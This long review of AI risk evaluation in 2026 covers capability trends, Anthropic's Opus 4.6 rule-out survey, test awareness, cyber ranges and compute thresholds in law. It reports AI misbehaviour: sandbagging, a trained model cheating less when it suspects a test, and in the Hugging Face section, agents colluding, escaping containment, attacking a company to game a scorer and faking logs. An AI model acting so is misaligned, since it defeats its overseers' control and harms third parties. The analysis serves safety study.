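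Lewis is right about claims such as "AI became ten times more capable this year". But assessors can answer some important questions without a scale that has equal steps. To estimate when models will complete half of the 100-hour tasks of a certain kind, they need only dates, hours, and a reason to expect the trend to continue. The same problem arises again if they treat 100 hours as a fixed amount of danger.

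### Using the curve to judge risk

The curve is most useful for planning. A developer that needs a year to build stronger safeguards should expect models' horizons to be three to ten times as long by the time it finishes. Both trends support this, and errors in the starting horizon hardly affect it. A safety plan that assumes models will change little would need a strong argument that growth is about to slow.

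The curve is a weak guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model's score on these tasks is poor evidence of its ability to help someone make a pathogen. The horizon is an imprecise measure even for cyberattacks, because it combines hacking with ordinary programming, and a model could be much better at one than the other.

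The 50% standard also isn't tied to harm. Someone who can easily repeat an attack may need far less than 50% reliability, while an agent trying to stay hidden through a long operation may need much more, since one mistake could expose it. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts would not have raised its success rate on those tasks much above two-thirds.

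A high horizon gives an assessor good reason to investigate further. METR examined confidential evidence from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A low horizon gives little reassurance, because the browser and compiler projects show that models can sometimes do far more than their horizons suggest. Developers who use these scores in release decisions also need tests that stay difficult for new models, but by May 2026 METR's own tasks could no longer reliably measure the strongest ones.

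## Claude Opus 4.6 and the attempt to rule out a dangerous capability

Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The model had passed most of the tests Anthropic used to rule out that ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that Opus 4.6 was below the danger threshold.

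### How a rule-out works

A rule-out starts from the claim that any model with a certain dangerous ability would pass a certain test. Evaluators give a model the test and try to get the best performance they can from it. If it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability.

Passing an easy test doesn't prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because a harmless model may pass it too. Anthropic sets some of its pass marks low on purpose, so that a score below the mark rules the ability out. A model that scores above the mark needs a closer look.

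Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would fail the test 5% of the time, and a harmless one 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.6%. If careless testing makes dangerous models fail half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 6%. Even with careful testing, once harmless models have improved so much that 95% of them pass, a pass leaves the chance at the original 10%.

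A dangerous model could fail the test if the test covers the wrong skills. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with only some of the skills needed for a dangerous task might learn the rest from information it encounters during the task.

Evaluators can also fail to get a model's best performance. To guard against this, Anthropic tests several versions saved during training, including some without the safety training that makes models refuse requests, and counts the best score among them. This helps most in assessing the risk of human misuse, because a model acting on its own might use abilities that nobody had managed to draw out.

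Finally, the score itself can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that an automated review found grading failures and other faults in the company's research tests. Anthropic thought these faults made little difference, because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result. It had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the testing software under time pressure, which would have given a model with bad intentions a chance to interfere. Anthropic found no sign of such intentions but expects the problem to grow.

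### The tests that Opus 4.6 passed

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its threshold for automating AI research, called AI R&D-4, was the point at which a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company worries that automated research could make AI improve too fast for anyone to assess the risks. For a model past the threshold, it had promised ASL-3 security, which it already had in place, and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals.

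These are some of the results on the tests for that threshold:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Small research projects like Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up kernels, the low-level routines that AI programs use | 100 times as fast | 190 times (427 with experimental tools) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast | 34 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21 to 22 |
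| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 66% |

Anthropic concluded that the tests were no longer useful for ruling out the threshold, and planned to drop them. That may go slightly too far, because failing the compiler task, which Anthropic estimates would take a person 40 hours, is still some evidence that the model is below the threshold. Opus 4.6 also solved an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard software problems, just under the 50% mark for a lower level of autonomy.

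The kernel result is a good reason not to rely on such narrow failures. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell just short of the eight-hour level with the standard tools but exceeded the 40-hour level with the experimental tools.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It included people in general research and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had focused on heavy users whose work might be unusually easy to automate.

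Eleven said this was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted those five. Some of their other answers had seemed inconsistent, such as doubts that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

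The staff said they had doubts because the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and had seen it finish week-long tasks in less than a day with some help. Anthropic had also found that Opus 4.6 failed many real research tasks that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher.

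In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule-out was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that models in the near future would probably cross the threshold. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which met the requirement for a written case that applies to models that cross the threshold. So if the survey was wrong, the mistake changed fewer of the safeguards than one might expect.

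Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, was more confident. It acknowledged that full automation was getting harder to rule out with tests, but called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". The two documents addressed somewhat different questions, since automating all of Anthropic's research is much harder than replacing a junior researcher. But the *Risk Report* also stated that none of the survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, without mentioning that five had first answered otherwise.

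### METR's review and other criticism

In May, METR (2026) published a review of this part of the Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the months since the release, which had brought no credible public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. Anthropic couldn't have known in February how those months would go, so METR's agreement is good evidence that the conclusion was right, but not that Anthropic had enough evidence when it decided.

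The survey's answer options were a serious problem. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

METR also criticised the survey's wording. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR was less concerned about the follow-up conversations. It saw only summaries of them, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. However, one of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been reached, so the accurate count was 15 people below 50% and one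 without a clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all of them had firmly said no, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

METR's most important objection is to the threshold itself. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, the work would not be fully automated, but progress could still become dangerously fast. Even a perfect survey about replacing junior researchers could miss that danger.

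In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that 50% was the wrong standard. Mowshowitz reasons that ruling something out means more than finding it unlikely, so someone who sees a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold should treat it as having crossed. Mowshowitz also suspects that people were reminded during the follow-up conversations how important it was not to say yes. The review includes a quote from Peter Barnett, who questioned rule-outs in a 2024 paper with Thiergart, saying that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development.

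Mowshowitz nevertheless thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards, and wrote in the first part of the review that other companies' systems were worse. Mowshowitz objected that the same process could easily give the wrong answer for a stronger model.

Anthropic had also surveyed staff about the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had set a rule for that survey. The model would count as below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put their speedup below threefold. Under that rule, the model could have counted as below the threshold even if a quarter of respondents had said it could do the job, though that many informed people saying so would be strong evidence of a real chance that it could. Anthropic set no such rule in advance for Opus 4.6. The original 11 to 5 split would have met the old rule's first condition,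 so the follow-up conversations mainly turned a divided result into an apparently unanimous one.

### Measurement or judgment

Asking the staff was reasonable because people who work with a model every day see failures that no fixed test covers. Anthropic argues that measuring a model's effects on real work could eventually be more accurate than testing it on a set of tasks, and the company already uses expert judgment to assess biological risks.

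The fault was in how Anthropic collected and reported the judgments. When people misunderstand a question, some will mistakenly say yes and others no, so contacting only those who said yes corrects only the errors that make the model look more capable. Some of the reported use was also of earlier versions of the model. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, details of how long people had used the model, and either an option for a chance below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

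These changes would improve the survey, but they would not settle how low the percentage has to be. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep a model under the ASL-2 safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic said it was unclear how far Opus 4.6 was from AI R&D-4. By that earlier standard, the company had not ruled the ability out. It had sensibly judged that the model was probably below the threshold, and the result of 0 out of 16 made that judgment look firmer than it was.

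The list of real tasks the model failed was probably better evidence than the survey, because outsiders could in principle check it. It would be more convincing if Anthropic published how often such failures happened and whether the experimental tools fixed them.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It could undermine attempts to rule out a dangerous capability, because a model could fail a test on purpose to appear harmless.

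Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but this is an incomplete measure of whether it recognises tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, yet Anthropic's other analyses suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often but was better at recognising a test when the institute asked.

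Anthropic also suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent awareness of being tested. The model then became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, while other results changed little. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether a request is a test could be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users.

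A later experiment gives clearer evidence that awareness can change behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. The model cheated significantly less on a coding test when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the evaluators wanted it not to cheat. Changing the instructions in this way made no significant difference to the version before this training. Anthropic deliberately produced a model that cheats, so the result doesn't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary models.

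These findings mostly concern how models tend to behave, and there is less evidence that models hide their abilities. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance, and researchers checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found no explicit cases in Opus 4.6. Anthropic warned that this kind of check could easily miss subtle underperformance if the model never mentioned it.

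Mowshowitz suggests comparing results on dangerous tasks with results on related harmless ones, and found a suspicious gap in biology. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on questions about engineering harmless organisms, up from 52% for Opus 4.5. But experts who used Opus 4.6 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus averaged 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5.

The time each group had is a simpler explanation than a model hiding its abilities. The experts with Opus 4.6 had three days and those with Opus 4.5 had four. An earlier group had two days with Opus 4 and made 8.4 errors. Across the three groups, errors fell as the time allowed rose, so it is hard to say how much the models contributed.

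The research tests were less vulnerable to deliberate failure in this case, because Opus 4.6 passed most of them. The survey was more vulnerable, because a model that held back during ordinary work would also have misled the people who answered.

Outside evaluators had little time to look into this. The UK institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not reach a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo would have needed more time. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thought this awareness came mostly from tests sharing recognisable wording. If so, more realistic tests would help, although evaluators would have to keep improving them as models got better at telling them apart from real use.

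### The cost of harder tests

Replacing saturated tests with harder ones gets more expensive with each new set. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $100,000 to make. It was very hard for AI in early 2024, but leading models had nearly mastered it about a year later.

If evaluators want 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, with two people completing each one for comparison, they need 3,200 hours of specialist work. This could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks. A large AI company can afford this, but a university group or small nonprofit may not be able to.

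Time is the harder constraint. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months and a test takes six months to build, those horizons will have about tripled by the time the test is ready. The 32-hour tasks would already be too easy to rule out much, because the best public models would complete nearly half of them, assuming METR's latest time horizon of 27 hours and the same shape of curve as in its original study.

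If progress continues at this pace, by mid-2027 probably no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous abilities in the strongest models. Evaluators can save time by estimating how long tasks take people, as METR did for most of its new tasks, but this makes the results less certain. They can also use unsolved research problems, which need no answer key. But once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so each problem can be used for only one round of tests.

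The alternatives to benchmarks also have limits. It takes months to run a trial that measures how much AI helps people, and companies release new models faster than that. Outside forecasters may lack inside information, and the public may distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Outside auditors with access to company records could help, but this arrangement is new.

If models keep improving, one of them will eventually have the dangerous ability, and an accurate test will show that it does. A company whose safety plan depends on ruling the ability out will then need another plan, no matter how much money it has.

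### Rule-outs after Opus 4.6

Anthropic changed its approach within weeks. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, introduced regular risk reports that cover the company's safeguards as well as its models' abilities, with provision for outside review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. GovAI thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies respond.

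The new policy also redefined the threshold for AI research. A model now reaches it by helping to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic soon clarified this in version 3.1, because readers could take it to mean either that AI as a whole improves twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median employee estimated a productivity gain of 100%, so under the second reading the model might already have crossed the threshold.

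The new threshold partly addresses METR's objection, since it counts acceleration short of full automation. But Anthropic replaced the old threshold as its models were approaching it, and Mowshowitz now expects AI companies to change their thresholds whenever a model crosses one without seeming dangerous. That may be sensible in a single case, but it makes setting thresholds in advance less useful.

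For later models, Anthropic has relied more on explanation. The Opus 4.8 system card includes notes on Anthropic's reasoning and examples of where the model falls short of human researchers, such as fabricating information and ignoring corrections. Examples like these are easier to evaluate than a vote. But people make mistakes too, so the examples need to come with a measure of how often the model fails in these ways. Mowshowitz thought the failures Anthropic described in its next risk report, in August, sounded no worse than those of a junior employee.

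In that report Anthropic judged that it had not reached the new threshold, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. Anthropic also introduced a test called CoBench, in which models have to find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%.

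Real problems from a company's own work are a promising source of difficult tests, because the staff have already found the answers. Anthropic excluded the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which leaves more room for improvement. But a score below 85% is at best evidence that a model cannot replace the whole research staff. A model that falls well short of that could still double the pace of progress.

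## Cybersecurity tests and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

Hacking tests give some of the most definite results in AI risk assessment, because it is usually clear whether a model has taken over a computer network. Whether a model could replace a junior researcher is partly a matter of opinion. Hacking tests can still overstate or understate risk, and in July 2026 one such test led to a real break-in.

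### Three simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack and take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

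In AISI's test, Mythos Preview started with access to the network, faced no defenders and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and it followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network.

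On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
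| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

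The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The 12 successes therefore don't show how often it would have succeeded from the intended starting point, or against people trying to stop it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. In April, AISI announced plans to do so, but its hardest range still had no active defenders in December.

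These conditions matter less when comparing the models. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without its safeguards, and it failed. The setup error can't explain the difference unless only the newer models had the head start.

### What zero successes show

Before the Astra models, an assessor could have cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as evidence that AI could not break into a well-secured network. The strength of such evidence depends first on the number of failures.

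If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p at 9.5%, the chance of 30 failures in a row is 0.905^30, or about 5%. So a model that fails all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 10%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. For 10 attempts, the number Opus 4.6 made on The Last Ones, the exact limit is 26%.

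At a 10% success rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without a success. The median cost of a successful run by GPT-6 Astra was $429, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $129,000. A government or a large developer could afford that, though failed runs might cost more because the model keeps going until its budget runs out.

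Repeating a test does not make up for conditions that are too restrictive. AISI stopped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further than the model did in the test.

A model may also fail a test for a reason that has little to do with the danger in question. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on a network that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was very weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial controls. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

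Even a large number of failed attempts is evidence only about the model that made them. In a long attack, a modest improvement in reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure into frequent success, because the model has to get every step right. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability 90%, it completes the whole attack only 3% of the time and has about a 70% chance of failing 10 attempts in a row. If the next model completes each step with probability 98%, it completes the attack 52% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration.

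Partial results give better warning. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges of varying difficulty that use real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100% between the same two models. An assessor who saw only the Zero Energy results would have had no warning of the improvement and might then have overestimated it.

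### When scores overstate the danger

High scores can also make a new model seem more dangerous than it is. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It separated two skills an attacker needs, finding a software flaw and developing an exploit (a way to use the flaw).

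The evidence of a jump in exploit development was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because several of the benchmarks were close to saturation.

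The evidence about finding flaws was much less clear. Every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was saturated, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had reported. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect extra spending as well as a better model, because Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software. If they had spent that much on searching with older models, they might have found many of the same flaws.

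The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited software library, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. However, after so many checks, curl may have few flaws left for any model to find.

Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages at this task were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. The April announcement may therefore have exaggerated how much had changed. This is not very reassuring about the overall danger, because if older models could find the same flaws, attackers could have used them to do so sooner. Epoch AI thought that wide access to models like Mythos would force software makers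 to fix flaws much faster.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited known weaknesses, often using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The harm the NCSC described therefore depended more on who could get access to a model, and on which organisations had neglected basic precautions, than on the highest score any model had reached.

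### The break-in at Hugging Face

One benchmark in Epoch AI's review, ExploitGym, contains 898 known flaws in real software. A model has to use each flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the flaws cannot be exploited in this way. Epoch AI corrected for this by treating 65% as a perfect score, so a model that solved 40% of the tasks would score about 62%.

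That correction fixes the score, but the impossible tasks also affected how models behaved during the test. In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents at once. OpenAI had not enabled internet access, and it intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

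Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaws. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, so they could try to fool it.

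OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a somewhat different explanation. It calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, although it also describes how much the agents reasoned about the scorer. METR's account fits the later stages better, because by then many agents were convinced that their tasks had no proper solution to look up.

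The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. According to OpenAI, the whole effort did not improve their scores, so the final results alone would not have revealed the break-in.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

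METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records of agents' actions to examine. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the records. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Hugging Face detected the attack independently, so the basic facts of the break-in do not depend on these readings, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

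### The isolation and supervision around the test

ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw, not whether the surrounding computers will contain the model or whether anyone will notice if they don't. In July, the agents shared an internal software-installation service that did not keep its users' activity separate. They used the service to communicate and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

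METR thinks that by working together, the agents also reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Tests of a single agent would not have measured what the agents could do together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found the model clearly limited against hardened targets and in coordinating operations. OpenAI had rated its cyber ability "High". A model would reach the higher "Critical" level if, for example, it could carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The research model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Banks' VaR models had a similar gap, since they treated each firm as if it acted independently of the others.

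OpenAI had tools that might have prevented the break-in. It used AI monitors to read agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. In a later test, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

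People at OpenAI had also seen warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team repaired it, which happened to erase the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or its significance. By July 8 agents had built a new board.

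Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot".

Other evaluators had trouble with containment too. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly using basic methods. In AISI's tests, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions and tried to deceive real people, according to RANE (2026).

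Evaluators remove safeguards so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. But without safeguards, a model can also do more harm if its isolation fails, and this risk grows as models improve. Monitoring can reduce the risk without making the model refuse the task. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

OpenAI also tests whether models do only what they have permission to do, and reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on this than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests address the cause of the July incident more directly than tests of skill, but finding no violations doesn't rule out rare ones either. If a model exceeds its permissions in one run out of 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents at a time could have several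 such cases in a single evaluation, and in July a single agent started the message board that about 1,200 eventually used.

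## Compute, training loss and benchmarks as triggers for rules

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had once opposed the law. In August it asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

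The gap probably comes from SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, which covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. The law uses a separate threshold, based on computing power, to determine which models it covers.

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power to decide which models need special rules. OpenAI has proposed a threshold based on training loss, and the European Union also accepts benchmarks as evidence. All of these measures were first used to describe progress. Once crossing a threshold brings new duties, a company has a reason to keep its number from crossing it. Banks had a similar incentive when their own risk estimates determined how much capital they had to hold.

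### Thresholds for computing power

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

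SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and defines a model above it as a "frontier model". A developer that releases one must publish a report on it, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same figure, when no known model had reached it.

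Computing power appeals to lawmakers partly because developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas benchmark scores require a model to test. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. Training runs of this size are also expensive, so universities and small companies fall below the thresholds.

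An inspector can check the compute figure against a company's hardware. Suppose a company has 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips and gets 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each. Together the chips perform 10^19 operations per second, and would cross the European threshold after about 12 days and the Californian one after about 116.

### Claude models below the Californian line

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had usually been too high. Comparing this disclosure with the legal thresholds requires knowing which operations each law counts.

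SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages of training. On that basis, most of the 2026 Claude models were below California's threshold.

The European count is broader because a recital to the AI Act adds the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. If a larger model wrote some of the text that a Claude model learned from, the computing power used to write it should count too. But the European threshold is so much lower that the difference may seldom matter. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that recent Opus models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and trained on 60 tokens for each of them. That is about 7 × 10^25 operations, below California's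 threshold and seven times Europe's. Nesov had revised the guess to fit Anthropic's statement, so it is only an illustration.

Nesov also thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a "frontier developer" under SB 53, but the duty to publish a report applies only to models above that threshold. If Nesov is right, Claude Opus 4.6 was probably below it, though Anthropic could barely rule out that this model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic published a long system card for it anyway, but a less open company could have released a similar model without one.

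The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. Nesov estimates that the improvements of 2026 made the same computing power about three times as effective. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26, and after two more improvements of that size, with about 10^25. These numbers are guesses too, but Kaplan likewise attributes most recent progress to better algorithms.

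In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on advanced AI assumed stronger models would come from bigger pretraining runs. Companies were already turning to reasoning models. Neither law counts the computing power a model uses while it answers.

Disclosure rules can still work despite some leakage of this kind. Such leakage is a bigger problem for international agreements to slow AI, many of which would rely on monitoring large groups of chips. As backslashN points out, these plans assume that nobody can build a dangerous model on hardware too small to monitor. Nesov replies that whether this holds depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be well above 10^26.

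### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on loss

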